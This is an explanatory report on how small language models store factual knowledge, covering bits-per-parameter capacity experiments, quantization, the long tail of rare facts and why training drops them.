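# Knowledge compression in small language models: which facts are lost, why concepts may matter more, and what retrieval can replace

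## How a language model holds knowledge and how that knowledge is tested

A language model is a computer program that continues text by estimating which words are likely to come next. A chatbot is such a program continuing a conversation. When it answers a question without outside help, it uses a fixed set of numbers, which its developers adjusted by running the program over an enormous amount of text. Knowledge compression is the effect of that adjustment, which condenses trillions of words into a few billion numbers and loses most of the detail. Small language models, the kind that fit on a phone, lose the most. They can make up for some of the loss by looking things up, so their developers can choose which knowledge to keep in the model.

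### Parameters, tokens and training

The adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*, also called weights. A model may have 3 billion of them, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Text reaches the model as *tokens*, which are short strings of characters. A common English word is usually a single token, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that rare names break into several.

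During *pretraining*, the main stage of training, a model learns from text rather than from facts entered one by one. It repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this penalty.

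Grammar, arithmetic and memorized facts all help a model lower the same penalty during pretraining. For example, a text about an imaginary small-town museum might say "The museum opened in 1887 and celebrated its centenary in 1987". Familiarity with English is enough to make "in" likely after "opened", but to predict "1887", the model must have seen this museum in its training data. A model that can add will then get "1987" right by adding 100 to 1887, even if the museum is new to it.

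*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's N parameters into three shares, N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling, which hold specific facts, procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and the language itself. The division is a simplification, since a single parameter may well serve more than one purpose, but it clearly shows the problem with small models. When N is fixed, a model can hold more of one only by holding less of the others, unless better training reduces the number of parameters one of them needs.

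### Facts and bits

Li defines a *fact* as a link between an entity, an attribute and a value that the model can't work out from anything else it holds. In the museum example, the museum is the entity, its founding year is the attribute and 1887 is the value. The centenary year is not a separate fact, because anyone who knows the founding year can compute it. When Li built a test of factual knowledge, he removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements.

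Facts defined this way can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so n bits pick out one option among 2ⁿ. Li's example is again a founding year. If the year could be any of the roughly 500 between about 1500 and 2025, specifying it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits (nine yes-or-no choices separate 512 options). In training, the penalty on the museum's date is also about 9 bits for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 500 years, and almost zero for a model that has stored the date.

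General knowledge reduces the information a model must store for the fact. If the model has learned that museums of this sort mostly date from the nineteenth century, it needs only about 6.6 bits to pick out one year from a hundred. Storing those bits still takes two or three parameters, at the published estimates of roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter.

### The long tail

Most facts rarely appear in text, while a few appear constantly. Badhe and colleagues describe the distribution as approximately Zipfian, meaning that the fact at rank r appears about 1/r times as often as the most common one.

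Suppose, as an idealised case, that a training text mentions a million facts, and that the number of times each appears is inversely proportional to its rank. If the best-known fact appears a million times, the thousandth appears a thousand times and the last appears once. The top thousand facts, 0.1 percent of the total, account for just over half of all mentions. About 90 percent of the facts appear ten times or fewer.

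Each occurrence of a fact in the training text is one *exposure*, and the many facts with few exposures make up the *long tail*. The term has no agreed definition, and Badhe and colleagues also include languages with little written material, specialist fields, and events too recent or too old to be covered well on the web. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured exposure by counting the training documents that contained the entities from both a question and its answer, and found that a model's accuracy on the question depended on that count.

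### Closed book and open book

The simplest way to find out which facts a model holds is to ask it questions without giving it anything to consult. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name "closed-book question answering" for this. The researchers further trained T5, a language model whose largest version had about 11 billion parameters, to answer questions with no other input. Most earlier systems had received an article containing the answer or had searched for one, so their correct answers were weak evidence of what their parameters held.

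An *open-book* test supplies a relevant text along with the question, and the choice of text matters. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave the same models closed-book and open-book tests. Some of the open-book passages came from the models' own training text, and others were those that had originally come with the questions. The paper compares the first kind to a textbook and the second to an answer booklet.

Outside the laboratory, nobody supplies the passage, so software has to find it, a process called *retrieval*. In its simplest form, a search program compares the question with a collection of documents and picks the passage that fits best, which for the museum might be a paragraph from the town's website. Other software adds the passage to the model's input next to the question, and the model uses both to answer. The model's parameters do not change, so the search has to run again the next time someone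 asks. The process can fail if the search returns the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one.

The form of the question also affects the score. Picking the museum's year from four options takes at most 2 bits of information, while producing it unaided takes about 9. Blind guessing among the four options also succeeds a quarter of the time. A model may therefore score fairly well on multiple-choice knowledge tests while storing much less than the score suggests.

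### What counts as small in late 2026

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, found that some published definitions set the upper limit between 5 and 10 billion parameters, while others depend on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. This report uses a limit of about 8 billion parameters.

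A small model can also be defined by memory instead of parameter count. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, a series of tests on phones, counts a model as small if it fits into 8 GB of memory after *quantization*, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Quantization can now shrink even a model with many parameters enough to meet this definition. A 27-billion-parameter model takes about 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), the company reduced one to 3.9 GB, at little more than 1 bit per parameter, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro.

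Apple blurred the line in another way in June 2026, when it described two models that run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion, but keeps most of them in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The overhauled AI features that include such models reached the public with iOS 27 in September (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*).

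The case for small models is mostly practical. Using a model in a data centre requires a network connection, costs money each time and sends the user's text off their device. A local model avoids all of this and can be quick. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which compares how well small and large models pick out relations between people and things in a text, estimates that a 360-million-parameter model takes 120 milliseconds per extraction on an ordinary processor. It also warns that logs and telemetry can still leak the data a local model processes.

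LFM3-1.7B, released on 27 October 2026, is a typical recent small model. It has 1.7 billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB when each is stored in 4 bits. Its designers timed the architecture on phones and a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 22 trillion tokens of text. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 88 terabytes, or 88,000 times the size of the model.

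### Never stored, squeezed out, or out of reach

If a model gives the wrong year for the museum on a closed-book test, there are three possible causes that the test can't distinguish. The year may never have been stored in the parameters, because the training text seldom mentioned it or because there was no room, which is an *encoding failure*. The year may have been stored, but shrinking the model after training removed it. Or the year may still be stored, but the question doesn't bring it out, which is a *recall failure*.

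Shrinking a model by quantization usually causes only a mild loss of knowledge. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applied three quantization techniques to models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 8-bit versions mostly matched the originals. The 4-bit versions recalled fewer facts, and within a model family the smaller model lost more, but the losses were modest and recall improved in a few cases.

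Pruning, which deletes parameters, does more harm, and much of it falls outside factual knowledge. In *UniComp* (2026), a pruned Llama model of 8 billion parameters kept 84 percent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 percent of its score on reasoning. This is only tentative evidence against the idea that a model can drop facts and keep reasoning, because the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and such tests can hide a good deal of loss. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that broad knowledge survives compression better than fine-grained and long-tail abilities do. A pruned model is also a larger model with parameters removed, so it may not resemble a small model that had to fit everything it learned into fewer parameters from the start of training.

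Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested encoding and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they gave the model the source text up to just before the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, in this case two about where Oasis first played and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A fact counted as encoded if the model got most of its gradable attempts right on either of the tasks with context. It counted as known only if the model did so on all four questions without context. The standard for recall is much stricter, so some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions.

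Even so, larger models clearly encode more facts. Gemma3, a family of open models from Google, failed to encode 85 percent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, far stronger models whose makers do not disclose their size, encoded 95 to 98 percent. They still failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12 percent when they could first write out intermediate steps. The big models mostly fail to recall facts they have encoded, while the 1-billion-parameter model mostly fails because it never encoded them, even though the facts came from Wikipedia, which is not an obscure source.

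Better prompting cannot recover facts that a model doesn't store, and a phone cannot hold a model many times larger at full precision. But a model that lacks many facts can still be useful. By Liquid AI's own figures, LFM3-1.7B beats a 9.7-billion-parameter rival on long tasks in a web browser, 38 percent to 29, but loses to it on a test of factual knowledge, 7 percent to 13. Caution may explain some of the gap in factual knowledge, because the smaller model is much more likely to decline a question than to guess. On another hard exam, access to search and other tools nearly doubled its score. Results like these give some plausibility to what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core", a small model that gives up encyclopedic knowledge to keep its ability to think and use tools. Whether giving up that knowledge is worthwhile depends on how much the model's thinking relies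 on it.

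## How many bits of fact a parameter can hold

The case for giving up facts also depends on how much room they take. A model's *knowledge capacity* is the most information a model of its size can store, usually given in bits per parameter. Capacity is hard to measure with ordinary training text because nobody knows how many bits of fact web pages contain, so researchers make up facts instead. If a computer draws every fact at random, a model can't work out any of them from the others, and the number of bits in the whole set is easy to calculate.

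### Counting the bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. For each person, the computer picked a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100, an employer from 263 and one of two pronouns. The biography also gives the city where the person works, but that follows from the employer and adds no information. The attributes of one person therefore contain

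log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

Names also contain information. Picking one of 160 million possible names takes about 27.3 bits, but the model only has to learn which names are in the set, not their order. With a million people, this reduces the figure to log₂(160 million / 1 million), or about 7.3 bits per name. Including the names, a million biographies hold about 55 million bits.

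To find out how many of these bits a model has learned, Allen-Zhu and Li run the biographies through it after training and add up the penalty, −log₂ p, on the names and attribute values. They ignore the penalty on filler such as "was born on". Whatever penalty remains is information the model lacks, so for N people

bits learned = N × (27.3 − name penalty) + N × (47.6 − attribute penalty).

A model that has learned only the lists of possible cities, employers and so on has a loss of 47.6 bits on a person's attributes, and counts as storing none of them. A model with a loss of 10 bits counts as storing 37.6. Even a perfect model has a loss of about 19.9 bits on each name, because it can't predict which of the million people comes next. This leaves the 7.3 bits counted for each name. Dividing the total number of stored bits by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and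 Li prove that, apart from small terms, the total is a lower bound on the information in the parameters, because a model with too few possible parameter settings cannot match all the datasets the computer might have drawn.

They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, mostly with a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the data came to 1.8 bits per parameter or less. Depth and width hardly mattered, and the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs did about as well. So did a version without feed-forward layers, the part of the network that many researchers had thought held the facts.

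The models could also use most of what they stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. Only models filled to capacity did noticeably worse at answering than at completing the original biographies, by a factor of about 1.2. The ability to answer depended on varied wording in the training text. A model trained on a single fixed biography of each person has nearly the same capacity in bits, but in the researchers' earlier work such models could answer almost no questions about the biographies they could recite.

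### Exposures, precision and junk text

When each fact appeared 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. This is closer to how often a moderately rare fact appears in real training text. The model's design also starts to matter at this level. GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to a type of feed-forward layer in the latter two that is harder to train.

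Reducing the precision of trained models from 16 to 8 bits barely affected their capacity, while reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits of fact per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need to train at low precision from the start. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this on the same kind of biographies. Their roughly 25-million-parameter model stored 1.72 bits of fact per parameter at 16-bit precision. Reducing it to 4 bits after training left less than 0.2, but training it at 4 bits preserved 1.0, or 1.23 when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) stayed high until the last tenth of training.

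This matters for phones, where memory is the limit. A gigabyte holds 1 billion parameters at 8 bits or 2 billion at 4. At the best rates Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured, the 8-bit model would store about 1.7 billion bits of fact and the 4-bit model about 2.5 billion. These estimates extrapolate a long way from tiny models. They are also hard to reconcile with the mild losses that Wang and colleagues found in much larger released models at 4 bits. One possible reason is that the biography models were filled to capacity with random facts, which left no room to absorb rounding errors.

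The results for *ternary* models, whose parameters take only three values, are harder to interpret. Under a common training schedule, these models acquired knowledge and then appeared to lose most of it, ending with as little as 6 percent of the 16-bit model's capacity. Almost all of the apparent loss came from the birth month, which the models had never learned but became far too confident about. Their other predictions stayed the same, so Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge really disappeared. With the gentler schedule, ternary models reached about a quarter of full capacity.

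A *mixture-of-experts* model runs only a few of its many blocks of parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 blocks per layer that used under 9 percent of its parameters at a time, and its capacity per parameter, counting the idle ones, fell only 1.3-fold. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily quantized small models, likewise suggests that stored parameters protect knowledge even when idle. If this holds for Apple's phone model, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, its capacity for facts should be closer to that of a 20-billion-parameter model than to that of a model with 1 to 4 billion.

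Junk text reduced capacity the most. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model's capacity for them fell 20-fold, to roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. With 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. The model stored almost none of the junk, so the harm came from slower learning rather than lost space. Highly repetitive junk about only 1,000 people did no harm.

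An easy partial remedy is to put a special marker in front of every useful biography, which cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. In real training text, a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page could have the same effect, without anyone telling the model which sites are reliable.

### Random strings and the 3.6-bit figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. The strings had no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize them.

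Their measurement treats the model as a compression program. The sum of −log₂ p over a string is the number of bits needed to write it down with the model's help, and the saving compared with 704 bits is the amount the model has memorized. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete strings.

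Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the size of each parameter increased storage by only 9 percent, which fits the finding that models can drop from 16 bits per parameter to 8 without losing facts. Most of the digits in a parameter seem to add little storage capacity.

Real text is harder to measure, because a model can predict some of it without having memorized it. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. For a piece of text x,

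bits memorized = log₂ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x).

Suppose the reference model gives the museum's founding year, 1887, a probability of 1 in 100, so encoding the year takes 6.6 bits. If the trained model gives it 1 in 2, encoding takes 1 bit, and the model has memorized 5.6 bits. The centenary year adds nothing to this total, since both models can calculate it by adding 100. The method can miss facts that the small model has stored. In practice, the reference is a model trained on much more text, often a larger one, and if it predicts the museum's date as well as the small model does, the method counts no memorized bits for that date. On real text, the method therefore measures information specific to the training set.

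When there are more random strings than a model can hold, the total amount it memorizes stays the same and it stores less of each string. With real text, memorization rises to a peak as the dataset grows, then falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has never seen. These predictions first get worse as the dataset approaches the model's capacity, then improve quickly once the dataset exceeds it, a pattern called *double descent*. Morris and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to generalize, saving space by storing what the examples share.

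Every small model now in use is far past that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, LFM3-1.7B could memorize about 770 megabytes, but it was trained on about 88 terabytes. If the explanation is right, lack of space helps push a model towards general patterns. But the experiment used 64-token snippets and did not separate facts from wording, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens to facts.

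### Why the figures differ

Neither paper isolates the cause of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. One possible cause is the English in the biographies, which takes up parameters but isn't counted in the measured bits. Another is training time. Morris and colleagues showed their models about 2 billion strings in each run, so each string in a set of 36,000 appeared about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. The tasks also differ, because a model recites a string from its beginning but has to recall a fact from a person's name, wherever that fact appears in the text.

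Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, removed the first two differences. They trained very small models on bare facts of the form (Paris, capital_of, France), with random values and no surrounding sentences, for up to 40,000 exposures. They then looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. For the six largest sets, of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, that model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Neither English nor a shortage of exposures seems to explain most of the gap. The remaining possible explanations are the need to link names to values and perhaps the requirement of a perfect score, since the random-string test gives partial credit.

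Other experiments give different estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-string method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model, and found a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The range of 2 to 4 bits that Li adopts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fairly summarizes the two best-known experiments, but capacity depends on the data and the training as well as on the model.

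Basareh and colleagues also dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size. They found that the width of the smallest sufficient model grows only logarithmically with the number of facts, so 4,617 parameters were enough for 49,920 facts. This count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token. Each of the 16,640 entities had its own token, and the table made up 99 percent of the model.

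Most of the facts must have been stored in the table. Choosing one of 16,640 entities 49,920 times takes about 700,000 bits, but 4,617 parameters of 32 bits each can hold fewer than 150,000. With every parameter counted, capacity levels off near 2 bits per parameter, so the result does not give small models a way around the limit.

### How many facts fit into a billion parameters

A model with 1 billion parameters that each hold 2 bits can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. If a fact takes 100 bits, including the name of its subject, the model can store at most 20 million facts.

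The 100 bits are a rather loose assumption. The museum's founding year takes at most 9 bits, and the rest encode the museum's name. Several facts about the same museum can share a single copy of the name. If the name takes 60 bits and ten attributes take 10 bits each, the total is 160 bits, or 16 per fact. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result.

| Change to the starting case | Bits per parameter | Bits per fact | Facts in 1 billion parameters |
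|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 20 million |
| Ten facts share each name | 2 | 16 | 125 million |
| Capacity as for random strings | 3.6 | 100 | 36 million |
| 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10 million |
| Half of the parameters do other work | 1 | 100 | 10 million |
| Shrunk to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 100 | 7 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven parts junk | 0.05 | 100 | 500,000 |

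The changes can also combine. A model that learned each fact from 100 exposures and uses half of its parameters for other work would hold 5 million facts.

Some of a model's parameters are needed for tasks other than storing facts. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 200,000 facts, either alone or with an equal number of exercises in judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the exercises added, the model memorized fewer of the facts, and it did slightly worse on the exercises than a model trained on them alone. Exercises in telling favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones had the same effect.

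The size of this effect in a full language model is uncertain. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up some of the room. The argument is theoretical and is meant to justify a modelling assumption. No measurement supports the size of the reduction.

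### Wikipedia in 7 billion parameters, Wikidata in 1,000 billion

Two estimates from 2024 seem to contradict each other. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. Lu and colleagues conclude that memorizing Wikidata, the public database of facts that supplies parts of Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

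The two groups define capacity differently. Lu and colleagues define it as the largest set of facts from which a model can reproduce about 95 percent exactly, so a nearly correct date counts as wrong. They exclude the embedding table from the parameter count. They trained their models on isolated facts from a register of Chinese companies and from Wikidata. Their Wikidata estimate assumes 100 passes through the data, but in their tests on the company facts, capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

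Even so, the two groups roughly agree on how much a parameter can hold. Lu and colleagues allow 1,000 billion parameters for 15 billion facts, or about 67 parameters per fact. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, this comes to 67 bits per fact, which is plausible for a value and a share of a name. The groups disagree almost entirely about the amount of material. At 67 bits each, 15 billion facts contain about 1,000 billion bits, roughly 70 times the 14 billion that Allen-Zhu and Li give as an upper limit for Wikipedia and the textbooks.

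Both amounts are doubtful. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion, and simply state that they believe the two together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. The sentence about the museum's opening and its centenary has eleven words and carries 6.6 to 9 bits, or 0.6 to 0.8 per word, not counting the name. Much of a textbook is explanation or repeats other textbooks, so the average could well be lower, but nobody has measured it.

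The Wikidata figure is probably too high. It counts *triples*, the units in which the database exports its contents. BigDATAwire (2025) reports about 16 billion triples for 116 million items, or nearly 140 per item. One statement can take several triples if its sources and qualifications are included, and other triples hold labels and descriptions in hundreds of languages. According to *Getting the Most Out of Wikidata* (2018), the database then had about 400 million statements and 1.2 billion short descriptions.

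By early 2025 it had roughly 1.65 billion statements. Storing them at 67 parameters each would take about 110 billion parameters, or about 55 billion if 1,000 exposures doubled the capacity. A small model with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter and 100 bits per fact, could hold 160 million facts, about a tenth of the total.

Lu and colleagues' estimate also rests on a straight line fitted to models with at most 308 million parameters outside the embedding table, then extended more than 3,000-fold. Basareh and colleagues object that those models were trained too briefly and with only partly tuned settings. Lu and colleagues also found that models usually waste space by storing a fact and its reverse as if they were unrelated, and do the same with facts that follow from other facts. Basareh and colleagues saw the same waste when they tuned only two training settings, but when they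 tuned more, models needed less space for data in which some facts followed from others.

The claim about Wikipedia describes ideal conditions, in which a model is trained on every fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording and with little junk data. Most long-tail facts get far fewer exposures.

A model's capacity also doesn't determine which facts it keeps. A model with room for 20 million facts could hold any 20 million, and the biography experiments can't show which ones it would keep, because every person in the useful set appears equally often. In real text, common and rare facts compete for the same parameters.

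## Why rare facts are the ones dropped

Training lowers a language model's average prediction error over the whole text, so a fact that appears a million times counts a million times as much as one that appears once, regardless of which matters more. A model without room for every fact gets the lowest average error by keeping the common ones. During training, a small model may also learn a rare fact from one passage and forget it before the next mention.

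### Filling a limited memory

Suppose a model can store M bits of fact. Fact i takes bᵢ bits, and pᵢ is its frequency, the share of all predictions that depend on it. Whenever the text calls for a fact the model lacks, the penalty is about bᵢ bits, like the 9 bits for the museum's founding year. Storing the fact removes this penalty and lowers the average by pᵢ × bᵢ. If xᵢ is the portion of fact i that the model stores, from 0 to 1, the best selection solves

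maximize Σ pᵢbᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ bᵢxᵢ ≤ M.

Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem. A hiker filling a small bag with loose foods such as rice and nuts gets the most value by packing the food worth most per kilogram first, then the next best, until the bag is full. For facts, the value per bit is pᵢbᵢ / bᵢ, which is just pᵢ. A 9-bit founding year and a 16-bit birth date therefore have the same value per bit if they come up equally often. The best selection stores every fact above a certain frequency and none below it, because otherwise the model could lower its average penalty by replacing a rarer fact with a more common one.

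In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove that in the simplest case, where all facts are equally frequent, each stored bit lowers the average penalty by that frequency, however many bits each fact takes.

Storing a fact can also require storing a name. If the museum's name takes 60 bits and storing it helps with nothing else, a 10-bit fact about the museum takes 70 bits, so it has to come up seven times as often as the cutoff to be worth storing. An isolated fact about an obscure entity is therefore a worse use of space than an equally rare fact about an entity the model already stores.

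### A billion facts

Suppose there are a billion facts and each is mentioned with a frequency proportional to 1/rank. The top n facts then account for a share Hₙ / H₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ of all mentions, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is roughly ln n + 0.58. The table uses the earlier estimates of 2 bits per parameter and 100 bits per fact, for a model that only stores facts.

| Facts kept | Parameters needed | Share of facts | Share of mentions |
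|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 10 million | 500 million | 1% | 78% |
| 100 million | 5 billion | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 100% | 100% |

On a test that draws questions in proportion to how often text mentions each fact, the 500-million-parameter model scores 78 percent. Each tenfold increase in size adds only about 11 percentage points, so a model a hundred times larger scores 22 points higher. On a test that draws evenly from the list of facts, the small model scores 1 percent.

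The average score is a poor guide to whether a model knows the fact at rank 50 million. The models with 50 million and 500 million parameters both lack this fact, although the larger one scores ten points higher on average. A user who asks about it needs a model with at least 2.5 billion parameters. The cutoff also depends on how often facts appear in the training text, which may differ a lot from how often users ask about them. The museum's founding year, for example, may be rare in that text but come up often in questions from the museum's staff.

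The percentages depend on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank^0.8 instead of 1/rank, the top 1 percent of facts would cover only about 39 percent of mentions.

### Competition from ordinary text

Facts also compete for space with everything else that helps to predict text. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to show that storing more information about general rules leaves less room for facts that don't follow from those rules.

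Gu and colleagues tested the competition directly. They mixed invented biographies, like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right value.

When 320,000 biographies made up a fixed share of the training text, small models learned almost none of them, but accuracy jumped to over 60 percent above a certain model size. The share of biographies had a similar threshold. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the text, and began to improve only above 30 percent. A 410-million-parameter model, given 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero accuracy at shares up to 30 percent and reached 80 percent accuracy at a 40 percent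 share.

At a share of 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero in both models even after Gu and colleagues extended training 16-fold for the smaller one and 4-fold for the larger one, so that each biography appeared between 200 and 3,000 times.

The knapsack argument explains the jumps. Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture and p the frequency of each fact within them. One more bit spent on the biographies lowers the average penalty by r × p, regardless of how many facts the model already stores. Web text has diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns come first. Gu and colleagues assume that its penalty falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α), where A, C and α are constants. The next bit spent on web text then lowers the average penalty by

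(1 − r) × αA × M^(−(α+1)).

As long as this is larger than r × p, a model that minimizes its average penalty uses all its capacity for web text. Once the model is large enough that the two are equal, it uses any additional capacity for the biographies until it has stored them all. The change is abrupt because the biographies are equally frequent, so they all reach the cutoff at the same model size. Facts in real text differ in frequency and should reach it at different sizes, so knowledge should grow more smoothly as models get larger.

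The same calculation gives the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequency and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted 1.283, based on how quickly the penalty on web text fell with size. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In the example of a billion facts, the factor was exactly ten because the model had nothing else to store. Here it is higher because a larger model has already captured the most valuable patterns in ordinary text, so it can use a greater share of its capacity for rare facts.

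Released models show a similar power law when Wikipedia page views are used as a proxy for frequency. Observations like this can't establish that frequency is the cause, as *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) notes about its own comparison of released models. Showing causation requires training runs in which researchers control frequency and size separately, as Gu and colleagues did.

Long training failed here but worked for Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models recovered most of their capacity when the useful facts appeared 1,000 times among junk. The difference is probably due to the type of competing text. Their junk described people who each appeared too rarely to be worth storing, so it left most of the capacity for the useful facts. Web text contains an almost endless supply of patterns worth learning, and these take up capacity that rare facts would need.

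Deleting some facts from the training text can help a model learn others, as expected if frequency decides what it keeps. Gu and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model on a random quarter of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the text the same, so each one appeared four times as often. Accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 24 percent, so the model learned almost all the biographies it saw. Keeping 56 percent of the biographies raised accuracy to 40 percent, but at 62.5 percent each biography was again too rare to learn, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

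Shorter wording also makes facts more frequent, because more mentions fit into the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding short entries, containing only name, birth date and occupation, to the Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. When these entries amounted to 30 percent of the length of the original biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned about 20 times as many birth dates, even though the share of biographical text in the training mixture stayed at 10 percent.

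### Too many facts at once

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that accuracy falls below what a model's capacity allows whenever the facts in the training text contain more information than the model can hold. An ideal learner would avoid this shortfall by ignoring the surplus facts. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others, as they are in real text.

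Ye and colleagues therefore limit the number of facts in the training text and even out how often the remaining ones appear, using only the penalties the model receives during training. According to the plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, these penalties help identify facts that take up space but can't be learned. The method skips these facts and emphasizes rarer ones that the model can learn.

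On partly artificial data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a 110-million-parameter model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the text.

The small model did impressively in this comparison, but the larger one gained little from its size. With about 12 times as many parameters, it should have had room for about 12 times as many facts, yet it only matched a small model that had learned 1.3 times the usual number of facts. Something other than lack of room probably held it back, and many facts in Wikipedia may have appeared too rarely for it to learn them.

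In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) help explain why too many facts can do harm. They compare a learner that stores some facts and ignores others with one that must fit every fact into the same memory. In the second case, each additional fact leaves fewer bits for the others, so the model may get a fact wrong even after seeing it.

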